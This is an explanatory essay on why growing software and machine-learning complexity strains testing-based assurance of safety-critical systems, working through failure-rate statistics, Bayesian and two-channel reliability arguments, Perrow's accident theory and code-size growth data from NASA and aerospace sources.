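# Why software and machine-learning complexity raise the need for formal assurance in safety-critical systems

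## The argument from complexity and the terms it uses

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause other serious harm. Airliners, nuclear reactors, radiotherapy machines and railway signals are standard examples, and nearly all of them now depend on software. Engineers and computer scientists have argued for decades that as this software grows larger and more interconnected, testing alone can no longer show that the systems are safe enough, so developers also need mathematical proof and designs that limit the damage from failures. Machine learning extends the argument because some of these systems now contain parts whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written by programmers.

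Flight control is a good example. In a fly-by-wire airliner, sensors turn the pilot's movements of the controls into electrical signals, and computers combine these with readings of speed, attitude and acceleration to calculate how far each wing and tail surface should move. In August 2005 a Boeing 777, a fly-by-wire type, was flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur when its instruments showed that it was both going too fast and close to stalling. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. He returned to Perth and landed safely. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an accelerometer had failed. The unit that processes its readings had recorded the failure in memory, but because of a flaw in the program, the unit did not recheck the accelerometer's status after the power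 had gone off and on.

The missing check was a fault, a defect in a design or program. It did no harm while the accelerometer worked. The false airspeed readings were a failure, wrong behaviour in operation that a fault can produce. The number of faults alone does not measure a program's safety, because a program with many faults can seldom fail and a program with only one can fail disastrously.

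Risk combines how often a harm is expected to occur with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so engineers need a limit to design to. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and treats a system as safe when its risk is below that level. Passengers on a scheduled flight and crews on a military mission accept different levels of risk, even in the same aircraft. The tolerable level can also differ between two failures of one device. In an illustration from the National Research Council, people might tolerate a rail signal wrongly showing "stop" once in 10,000 hours, since the mistake only delays a train, but they would tolerate a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours.

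Engineers turn tolerable risk into targets for the parts of a system, often as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights might need level 1 and fly-by-wire flight control level 4. (Civil aviation has its own scale for software, from Level E, for failures with no effect on the aircraft's operation, to Level A, for catastrophic ones.) A higher level typically means more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on the design. But the level is still a target, and the National Research Council saw no scientific basis for inferring a minuscule failure rate just because a developer had followed the procedures for the top level.

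Checking a component requires a specification, a precise statement of what the component must do. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a model or program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. Both contribute to assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe.

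Testing is effective for physical objects because they behave continuously. A beam that holds ten tonnes and holds eleven will hold ten and a half. A program can behave very differently on adjacent values. One that stores a number in 16 bits may work at 32,767 and fail badly at 32,768. Proof covers the untested cases too, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. People want a traffic-light controller to prevent collisions, while its specification covers only the signals that come in from the sensors and go out to the lamps. To conclude that cars will not collide, one must also assume that the lamps light up on command and that drivers stop at red, and no proof about the program can establish either assumption.

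A machine-learning component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data instead of from a programmer's instructions. To build one that recognises pedestrians, developers collect labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce a score that measures the component's errors on those images. According to the National Academies, the training examples take the place of a written specification. This matters for proof because labelled images do not define what a pedestrian is.

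### Four things called complexity

People who call software complex may mean at least four different things.

The simplest is the amount of code, usually in lines. It is easy to count, which is probably why it turns up so often.

Another measure of complexity is the number of states a program can reach, where a state is one configuration of everything the program keeps track of. This number can be very large even when the code is short. A ten-line function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. If the program keeps data from earlier runs, the tester also has to consider sequences of inputs. A long table of constants, by contrast, adds thousands of lines of code but hardly any states.

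People may also use "complexity" to mean the interactions between parts. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a designer who has thought carefully about each component and each pair may not have considered the groups of three.

Finally, a neural network learns a function that nobody can read. The code that runs the network can be short, little more than repeated multiplication and addition, because nearly everything specific to the task is in the parameters. The National Academies committee considered it impossible to inspect the inside of a large network for errors and gaps in coverage.

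One kind of complexity can fall while another rises. Splitting a program into well-separated modules reduces interactions between its parts but often adds code. Replacing a hand-written image recogniser with a neural network may remove a lot of code but leave a function that no engineer can review. A claim that complexity makes systems dangerous is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of complexity it refers to.

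### Perrow's two properties

The best-known theory linking complexity to accidents concerns interactions. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where four failures that the operators could have handled individually combined. A system has interactive complexity, in his sense, when its parts can affect each other in ways no designer anticipated. It has tight coupling when a disturbance passes from part to part before anyone can isolate it.

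Martyn Thomas, a member of the National Research Council committee, described a car whose airbags went off if the driver pressed the brake while the radio was on and a rear window was moving. This is interactive complexity, because nobody had designed a connection from the window to the airbags and the wiring formed one by accident. The coupling is also tight, because an airbag inflates within a fraction of a second, leaving no time to intervene once the stray signal arrives. Simulation tools found the problem in the electronic design, and no manufacturer had to recall a vehicle. An interaction is therefore unanticipated only relative to the analysis people have done, and better analysis can reduce the number of unanticipated interactions.

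A system can have either property without the other. In Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, a dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, so people understand why it fails but cannot stop the failure. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants and aircraft have both properties, so Perrow expects them to have an occasional serious accident even if nobody does anything badly wrong. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

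The National Research Council adopted both properties and wrote that software-heavy systems tend to have them and that they correlate with the likelihood of failure. It cited Perrow's book and a series of incidents but gave no measured correlation. Perrow's views support the argument less than the citation suggests. He writes that most accidents are ordinary, preventable component failures, and he attributes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. He also does not recommend proof, and would instead redesign the most dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, scale them back, or abandon them.

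Sources also disagree about redundancy, the usual engineering answer to failure. The National Research Council held that redundant paths add components and code but not necessarily interactive complexity, and certainly not coupling. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, argued that redundancies may do more harm than good.

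### The six premises

With these terms in place, the argument comes down to six premises:

1. Safety-critical systems are growing more complex.
2. Complexity raises the risk of harmful failure.
3. Testing cannot give the confidence that the most critical systems require.
4. Proof can supply part of what is missing.
5. Machine-learning components worsen the problems in premises 1 to 3 and make proof harder.
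6. Other ways of reducing risk must therefore cover what proof cannot.

Premise 3 does not depend on premises 1 and 2, because a modest program that never grows is still hard to test if its tolerable failure rate is low enough. Premise 6 follows only if someone is going to build the system. Perrow's option of doing without it remains open, and the National Research Council also accepted that some systems might be impossible to build to an acceptable standard with the technology then available.

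That committee's 2007 report contains the first four premises and much of the last. The committee argued that the risk of a major catastrophe involving software was rising because improvements in dependability had not kept pace with growing complexity. Developers of critical systems did far more reviewing, documenting and testing than their commercial colleagues, but used the same underlying methods. The committee wanted regulators to treat software as "guilty until proven innocent", with the burden of proof on the developer. For high levels of dependability, it thought testing alone would rarely suffice and developers would also need analysis, sometimes including formal proof.

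The committee also argued that formal methods may be cheaper than conventional ones when the demands on a system are highest. Formal methods usually cost more when the demands are low, but the cost of conventional methods rises steeply as the demands increase. The committee limited this claim to small and medium-sized critical systems. For larger systems, it recommended a simple design in which each critical property depends on one small component, or at most a few, and these components are isolated from failures elsewhere. This recommendation is already a version of premise 6.

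The 2025 report addresses premise 5. Its committee found that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and because they come with no guarantee of consistent performance across all operating conditions. As an illustration, it compared 97 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the error rate of one in a billion that engineers commonly require of a whole safety-critical system. The comparison exaggerates a real gap, because a single misread photograph does not necessarily cause a crash and a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. How much the extra pictures help depends on whether the errors are independent, and a component that misreads one frame may well misread the next for the same reason.

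The committee did not rule out such components in critical systems. It asked for components with verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions, and for systems that reach the target even when their learned parts cannot, for instance by adding radar and lidar (laser ranging) for when the camera fails. It also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. These findings reflect the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, has since restated the problem in economic terms, saying that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications has sharply limited the technology's productive impact and will continue to do so.

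### The missing data on software failures

The National Research Council's 2007 committee acknowledged a weakness in its own case. The available data were too incomplete and unreliable to determine how dependable software is, whether it is getting better or worse, how many accidents it causes, or which development methods give the most dependability for the money.

It gave several reasons. A failed program leaves no fractured metal to examine. Investigators need the design documents, code and logs to reconstruct what happened, and often only the manufacturer, which has an interest in the outcome, has the expertise to read them. When hardware, software and operators all contribute to an accident, it is hard to determine how much was due to the software. Industry had no systematic reporting, and the largest collections of cases came mostly from the popular press.

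If nobody knows whether dependability is improving, nobody can have measured it falling behind complexity. The committee's thesis that it is falling behind is therefore better read as the judgement of experienced people who have looked at a series of cases, which has some value but does not establish a trend.

The committee responded to the shortage of data by putting the burden of proof on developers, who must provide evidence for each system where nobody can show that a method yields safe software. It also recorded the opposing view that the risk of a catastrophe is worth taking because sound software saves lives. The committee cited an estimate that 98,000 patients a year in the United States died of preventable medical errors, and it thought software could prevent many of these deaths. Holding back an unproved system can therefore also lead to deaths, so a regulator cannot decide what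 to do from premise 2 alone.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Code measurements can test premise 1, at least for the amount of code and the links between modules, but they are nearly useless for learned functions.

Premise 2 is harder to support. Accident reports can show that a particular mechanism exists, as with the Perth flight, but not how common it is, because investigators do not examine cases where nothing went wrong. *Accidents, Normal* makes this complaint about industrial plants, where investigators blame conditions A and B if both were present at an accident, and nobody looks at the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Accident rates per flight or per mile avoid this problem, but in aviation they seem to count against the premise. The fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies convert into one fatal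 accident in about 25,000 years for a person who flies every day. Highly complex aircraft can evidently be very safe, but airlines and manufacturers also work under strict certification and in what the National Research Council described as a strong safety culture, so the record cannot show how complexity would affect safety without them.

Premise 3 rests mainly on statistical theory. The amount of testing needed can be calculated from a tolerable failure rate and some assumptions about how the tests represent real use.

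The relevant evidence for premise 4 is experiments and case studies that compare verified programs with ordinary ones. The kind of fault matters as much as the number of faults. The National Research Council, citing Donald MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof*, reported that in fatal accidents, only 3 percent of the failures caused by developers' mistakes came from code that departed from its specification. Most of the rest came from wrong or missing requirements and from poor design for human users. Proving that code meets its specification would not fix those problems, although writing a precise specification may reveal some of them.

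Benchmarks of neural-network verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs for learned functions, bear on premise 5 because they show which properties a tool can prove, how large the networks can be and how long the proofs take. Data from systems in service are a better guide to whether those properties matter on a road or in a hospital. Service data also bear on premise 6, since they record how often a backup or a human operator had to step in and what happened next. The judgement of standards bodies and specialists is also relevant here, as evidence of what experienced people will accept when neither proof nor statistics can settle the matter.

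## How much testing a rare failure demands

The argument that testing cannot give enough confidence (premise 3) starts from a program's failure rate, but it is not obvious that a program has one. Unlike pumps and wires, a program does not deteriorate with age. If it gives a wrong answer for some input, it will do so every time the same circumstances recur.

Software failures are random because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive, just as nobody could have known when the accelerometer on the Perth flight would fail. For this reason, Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers it misleading to call software failures "systematic", as engineers often do to distinguish them from the random failures of hardware. Because failures depend on inputs, a program's failure rate depends on the environment it runs in, and the same operating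 system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

Suppose that a program receives K inputs an hour and that each has the same small probability p of making it fail, whatever came before. The program handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In t hours it receives Kt inputs, so the probability of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

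When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), which gives a more convenient form:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

The product Kp is the failure rate per hour, and its reciprocal is the average time to the first failure. Assuming that p is constant reduces the testing needed. If p changed during a flight, testers would need more tests because they would have to estimate it separately for each stage.

### The one-in-a-billion target

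Civil aviation's best-known target is a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for each kind of catastrophic failure. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives it from the life of a fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in that time. If each of ten subsystems can fail catastrophically in ten ways, the combined rate of all 100 possible failures must stay below one in 10⁷ hours, which allows 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Engineers use the term "ultrahigh reliability" when the required failure rate is below about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

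In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what such targets mean for testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the aviation figure. On average, such a system runs for 10¹⁰ hours before it fails, so a team testing one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With ten copies running side by side, the wait falls to about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that developers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant systems are expensive. Even if a failure did occur, a single one would be a poor basis for estimating a rate.

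The requirement looks just as severe when stated per input. A flight-control program typically reads its sensors at least ten times a second, so it handles at least 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability of failure during the flight at 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure per input must be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one wrong response in 360 trillion.

### Testing without a failure

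Assessors of critical software do not usually wait for a failure. They run the software for a fixed time and draw a conclusion if nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the software survives T hours with probability e^(−λT). The assessor wants software that is no better than λ to have only a small chance of getting through the test. Call that chance 1 − C, where C is the desired confidence. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives

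T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, software must run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 342,000 years, without failing. The factor of 3 comes from −ln(0.05). At 99 percent confidence, the factor is about 4.6.

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 (4 months) | 4,600 (6 months) |
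| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 (53 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million (5,300 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion (525,000 years) |

The times in brackets are for one copy running continuously. Several copies can share the hours, but even a whole fleet in service does not provide enough. If Rushby's 100 aircraft flew their combined service life of 10⁷ hours without a failure, the record would support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour at 95 percent confidence, which is 300 times the target. The aircraft would be retired before anyone could show that they met the requirement. The same formula applies to test miles for automated cars.

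The formula assumes no failures during the test. With one failure, showing a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour at 99 percent confidence takes 6,638 hours of testing instead of 4,605, according to Burns and Littlewood in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. Some assessors allow no failures. In the British nuclear industry, developers must fix the software after a failure, and assessors then treat it as a new program and restart the count.

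Programs may still be ultrahighly reliable. Littlewood points out that the service records of recent airliners have borne out the claims made beforehand. But there is a limit to how much reliability anyone can demonstrate before a system goes into service, when a regulator has to decide whether to allow it.

### Conditions on the test

Even the modest rows of the table depend on substantial assumptions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* partly in response to developers who want to "put in the numbers". In a scenario they describe as common, a developer has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a system at safety integrity level 3. On paper, that is more than enough hours, but they show that the operating system is reliable enough only if several conditions hold.

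One condition is that the future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that a similar distribution is not enough, using the example of maintenance modes in some critical programs. A particular combination of inputs puts the program into a state where technicians can inspect its internal data but it does not perform its critical function. The supplier's operating records will usually leave out maintenance sessions. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two sets of inputs match in every other respect.

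The record must also include every failure, even those hidden by another malfunction at the time. Successive runs must be independent, so no run can use data left over from an earlier one. The Linux kernel deliberately breaks this rule by leaving part of its memory uninitialised at start-up to seed its random-number generator. Some systems do meet the condition, and a nuclear protection system that returns to the same initial state after every demand and keeps no data from the previous one is a good candidate.

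Finally, the records must include everything that affects the result. The developer of one moderately critical application had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Failure-free operation with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence, however long it lasted.

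### Extrapolating from fixed faults

A program usually fails less often as developers find and repair its faults. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it, so the assessor can use the whole debugging history instead of only the final version's test record.

Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One of them, program A1, failed on 98 percent of inputs after one fault was removed and on 0.077 percent after six were removed. The logarithms of its failure probabilities fall roughly on a straight line. If the line continues, the program reaches the required failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input once developers have removed 23 faults. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so testers running ten inputs a second would need about 340,000 years to find it. For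 the other five programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

This calculation is optimistic about the model, since it extrapolates a line through six points across eleven orders of magnitude. Littlewood gives reasons to expect problems much earlier. Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and testers tend to find the frequent ones first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them helps less. In data from a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In IBM data from 1984, about a third of the faults in each of nine products were so rare that any one of them would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

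Littlewood's main objection applies even when the target is modest. The last repair may have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. Data from before the repair cannot rule this out. A cautious assessor has to discard that data and count only the failure-free time since the last change, so the table applies again.

### Testing faster than real time

Some systems receive inputs so seldom that a laboratory can run through decades of them quickly. If testing one input takes R hours, the expected time to the first failure is R/p. Using the approximation p ≈ P/(Kt), where P is the permitted chance of failure in a mission of t hours, this becomes

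test time ≈ RKt / P

The length of the test is therefore proportional to K, the number of inputs per hour in real use. Butler and Finelli kept their target of 10⁻⁹ for ten hours and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. At ten inputs a second, the result is again 1.14 million years. At one input an hour it is about 32 years, at one a day 1.3 years, and at one a month 16 days. These are expected times to a first failure. A failure-free test at 95 percent confidence takes three times as long, so a system that receives one input a day needs about four years of testing.

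Developers cannot choose K freely. A flight-control computer needs ten or more readings a second, and slowing them down would make the aircraft harder to control. Systems with infrequent inputs also tend to do more work on each one, and the tester has to check every answer, which can take longer than producing it. Combining accelerated testing with a growth model does not make the method practical either. For a system with one input a minute, tested 1,000 times faster than real time against a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, finding the last necessary fault still took 19 to 66 years across the six programs.

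### Where measurement is feasible

Many critical functions are closer to the daily case than to flight control. A reactor's protection system has to act only when something goes wrong, so assessors give it a probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate. The computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had an original target of 10⁻⁴. Demonstrating this with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports that testers carried out a test on this scale, but only after licensing. The tests available at the time of the licensing decision did not represent real demands, and the experts concluded that the evidence as a whole supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A reassessment of the plant's safety case showed that 10⁻³ was good enough.

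Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers give up on measurement too easily, and shows how a safety analysis can mislead when it has no credible failure rate for software. In his example, a system fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup has one of 10⁻². Analysts often give the program an absurdly low rate, which makes C look like the problem. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence), ten times the rate for C, so the money should be spent on them instead. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten is enough to make this decision.

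He also shows that this much testing can be practical. About 4.6 million tests without a failure support a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ at 99 percent confidence. His team's test system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core when they used it on a control algorithm already in the field, so one core could finish in four hours. If a program is small enough, testers can try every input instead of relying on statistics. Three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags have 134 million combinations, which a 32-core machine could test at that speed in under four hours. Programs with larger inputs have far too many combinations to test them all.

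Ashmore concedes that continuously running real-time software is different, and that millions of hours of testing are barely plausible. As a partial remedy for monitoring software, he suggests testing every input that should trigger a safe shutdown, if there are few enough of them. His position is therefore compatible with Butler and Finelli's. They excluded slow systems that testers can speed up, and he writes mostly about small programs with moderate reliability targets, where refusing to measure throws away useful information.

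### What a prior belief can add

Before testing starts, an assessor usually knows a good deal about a program, including who wrote it, how simple it is and what the reviews found. Using Bayesian statistics, the assessor can use this knowledge to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates, then update them as failure-free hours accumulate.

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini applied this to ultrahigh reliability in 1993. In the simplest case, the assessor starts with no preference among failure rates. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another t hours works out as

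t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing, so a year without failure gives even odds for the next year. For a 10-hour flight, the chance of failure is about 10/t₀. Reducing that to 10⁻⁹ takes 10¹⁰ hours of failure-free operation, or about a million years, so the Bayesian calculation gives the same figure as Butler and Finelli's.

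A more favourable starting belief can act like imaginary failure-free hours added to the real ones. Suppose an assessor has tested a program for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that it will survive a million. The starting belief must then account for the other 999,000 hours, so the assessor must have been nearly convinced before the test began, and the test has contributed almost nothing.

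### The probability that a program is perfect

The calculation above assumes that every program will eventually fail, but a small program may have no faults, and then its failure rate is zero. Rushby, developing an idea of Littlewood's, calls software perfect if it will never fail in use. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, because a correct program meets its specification but can still fail if the specification is wrong.

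A given program either is perfect or is not, so it may seem odd to speak of a probability. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job with comparable methods. The probability of perfection is the chance that a program picked at random from this collection is perfect. It can also express an assessor's degree of belief. Since a perfect program never fails,

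P(program fails) = P(it fails, given that it is imperfect) × P(it is imperfect)

A program can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of failure is never greater than the probability of imperfection. A proof can lower the probability of imperfection that an assessor assigns to the program. The assessor can then use that probability in a risk calculation, even though the proof does not yield a failure rate.

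Even a moderate belief in perfection changes the even chance of the previous calculation. Take an assessor who is 90 percent sure that a program is perfect and has no idea how it would behave otherwise. If an imperfect version has probability x of surviving the first t₀ hours, then after a clean test the probability of surviving as long again is

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The assessor does not know x, but the expression never falls below 0.97. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only beliefs he or she can defend, then uses the least favourable starting assumptions consistent with them. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work from 2013 that combines evidence of fault-freeness with test results to make such cautious predictions. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* applies a similar approach to two diverse programs that work as a pair, updating a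 cautious initial estimate after a run of demands without failure.

Believing that a system is perfect helps less when the target is a failure rate per hour. In the worst case, an assessor who is 90 percent sure the system is perfect still needs about 40 million failure-free hours of testing to bring the expected failure rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is 25 times fewer hours than without the belief, but still infeasible. With a more realistic 10,000 failure-free hours, the assessor could meet the target only if the probability that the system is imperfect were below about 1 in 37,000.

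### A tested channel beside a possibly perfect one

The idea is more powerful when a system has two channels and either can bring it to a safe state. Channel A does the full job and is too complex for anyone to believe it is perfect. Channel B does only what safety requires and is simple enough to analyse thoroughly. At Sizewell B, the primary protection system has 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

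The obvious approach is to multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, but this requires them to fail independently, and experiments have shown that separately written programs do not. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the difficulty by claiming reliability for A and possible perfection for B. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

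P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The inequality is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The multiplication is valid because whether B is imperfect does not depend on the current input. If an assessor already knows A's probability of failure, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A will fail on the next demand. That chance might well change if the assessor learned that B had failed on that demand, because the demand is probably difficult.

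Rushby's example gives A a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and B a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴, whose product is 10⁻⁸. Testers can support the figure for A with the 46,000 demands of the Sizewell test. Showing 10⁻⁸ directly, at the same 99 percent confidence, would take 460 million demands. Burns and Littlewood apply the bound to continuously running systems that must meet deadlines, using analysis to establish B's timing and measurement to establish A's. They consider it reasonable to claim a rate below 10⁻⁷ missed deadlines per hour. Their claim covers only timing and assumes that the deadlines are right.

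The bound does not cover the opposite mistake, where B shuts down a healthy system. Rushby considers this mistake generally less serious and thinks a probability of imperfection between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ may be adequate for it.

### Where the doubt about a proof comes from

The least certain number here is B's probability of imperfection. The figure of 10⁻⁴ is a judgement, because no one has ten thousand comparable verified programs in which to count the imperfect ones. Rushby bases his judgement on an analysis of what can go wrong with a proof.

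Rushby is most worried that the formal statements do not mean what their authors think. Mechanical checks of a number of specifications written in a mathematical notation called Z, some of them from industry, found flaws in most. A good defence is to try to prove things that should follow from a specification and to confirm that things that should not follow do not. He worries next about gaps, such as the step from an algorithm proved correct to the code that actually runs, and testing the finished program helps with these. He worries least about errors in the proof software. Some theorem provers depend on only a small core of code (about 400 lines in one called HOL Light), and he knew of no case in which a false result from a major verification system had gone into wider use. He would divide most of the 10⁻⁴ between the first two concerns and allot 10⁻⁵ to the third.

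The theory behind a proof can also be wrong. Burns and Littlewood describe a method for checking that messages on the CAN bus, a network that links electronic units in cars, arrive on time. The method's proof was published in 1994, and manufacturers used the method for at least 20 million cars. It had been in industrial use for years when, in 2007, researchers found an error in the proof that could make an unsafe design look safe. Engineers worked out that no deadlines would be missed as a result.

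Rushby leaves wrong requirements out of his budget, although he thinks they are the main source of failures in safety-critical systems. He reasons that a simple monitor takes its requirements directly from the system's safety case, so an error there undermines the certification of the whole system. But the same error can also make both channels fail. An assessor's doubts about A and B may also be connected, so multiplying the two average estimates can give too low a figure. Burns and Littlewood argue that the doubts are separate for timing, because measurement and static analysis share no assumptions. For other failures, Littlewood and Povyakalo look for cautious results in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (2013). Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a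 1-out-of-2 system*.

A simple way to handle a shared doubt is to set aside a probability c that both channels are worthless. The bound then becomes

c + (1 − c) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If the figure for each channel is 10⁻⁴ and c is 10⁻⁵, the result is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times worse than the 10⁻⁸ that the product alone would give. More testing of A or a better proof of B would hardly change the result.

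## What measurements of code show about size, complexity and faults

Premises 1 and 2 are that safety-critical systems are growing more complex and that complexity raises the risk of harmful failure. Researchers have tested both on recorded data, mostly counts of lines of code and faults.

### Growth in spacecraft, aircraft and cars

*NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (NASA, 2009) examined the growth of flight software, the programs that run on board a spacecraft. NASA's chief engineer commissioned the study in 2007 after problems with flight software on various missions. It measured size in lines of source code, excluding comments. Software on robotic missions grew from 30 lines on Mariner 6 in 1969 to 5,000 on Viking in 1975, 8,000 on Galileo in 1989 and 555,000 on the Mars Exploration Rovers in 2004. The fitted trend is tenfold growth roughly every ten years.

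The growth rate depends a lot on where the series starts. From Mariner 6 to the 2005 Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, which had 545,000 lines, the code grew tenfold about every 8.5 years. From Viking to the same orbiter, it grew tenfold only about every 15 years. The last three missions in the series, from 2003 to 2005, had about the same amount of code. The data for crewed spacecraft have only three points: Apollo with 8,500 lines, the Space Shuttle with 470,000 and the International Space Station with 1.5 million.

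Flight software showed no upward trend in size at three of the centres. At Goddard Space Flight Center, the software for missions between 1997 and 2009 ranged from 28,400 to 149,500 lines, in no particular order. Staff had expected this because many of Goddard's science missions resemble one another. A planned mission with three spacecraft flying in formation was going to need much more code, because it had twice as many control modes and sensors. Flight software seems to grow only when missions become more ambitious.

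The usual claim about aircraft is that the code on board doubles about every four years and has done so for at least five decades. It comes from AVSI, the aerospace research consortium behind the SAVI project. AVSI's examples show much less regular growth. The Boeing 777 had 21 times as much code as the 757 of ten years earlier, a doubling every 2.3 years. The F-22 fighter had 126 times as much as the F-16 of twenty years earlier, but the F-35, which flew about twelve years after the F-22, had only 1.4 times as much as the F-22. Over the 32 years from the F-16 to the F-35, the code doubled every 4.3 years, which is close to the claim. AVSI cites no source for the counts.

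AVSI's own figures do not support its further claim that development costs rise exponentially with the amount of code. All but one of its effort estimates fit a rule in which doubling the code multiplies the effort by about 2.14, so effort grows only slightly faster than size. The fit is so close that the estimates probably came from a cost formula, not from records of actual effort.

The software in cars has grown too. According to a chart in the NASA study, a typical General Motors car had a million lines of code in 1990 and was projected to have 100 million by 2010.

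### What line counts leave out

The NASA study gives the F-22 1.7 million lines of code in one place and 2.5 million in another. It gives the F-35 5.7 million, at least 2.3 times the F-22's count, while AVSI puts the ratio at 1.4. Such differences are common because projects count differently. As NASA explains, some include comments or other suppliers' code libraries and some do not. Some count code generated by a tool, and others count only what the programmers fed into the tool. The programming language also affects the count. One Goddard mission had an unusually high count because of a control program in assembly language, which needs many lines for even simple operations.

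The totals also include a lot of code that cannot hurt anyone. Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, wrote in the journal CrossTalk (2003) that on average about 10 percent of a military aircraft's software, or approximately 500,000 lines, was safety-critical. Doubling the size of a car's entertainment system raises the car's total, but the increase supports premise 1 only if the new code can interfere with the critical code, as the radio did with the airbags in Martyn Thomas's example.

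Code size does affect how much work a formal proof takes. German put the productivity of formal code verification at about five lines per person per day. At that rate, 500,000 lines would take 100,000 working days, or about 400 person-years. Tripling the amount of critical code would add 800 person-years, even if the extra code were simple.

The NASA team defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify, not as its size. It distinguished the complexity that the task requires from the complexity that designers add. Some of the growth comes from the task. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth, because the signals take too long. Other spacecraft are out of contact for days and must handle faults by themselves. Better processors also made software the cheapest way to add a new function.

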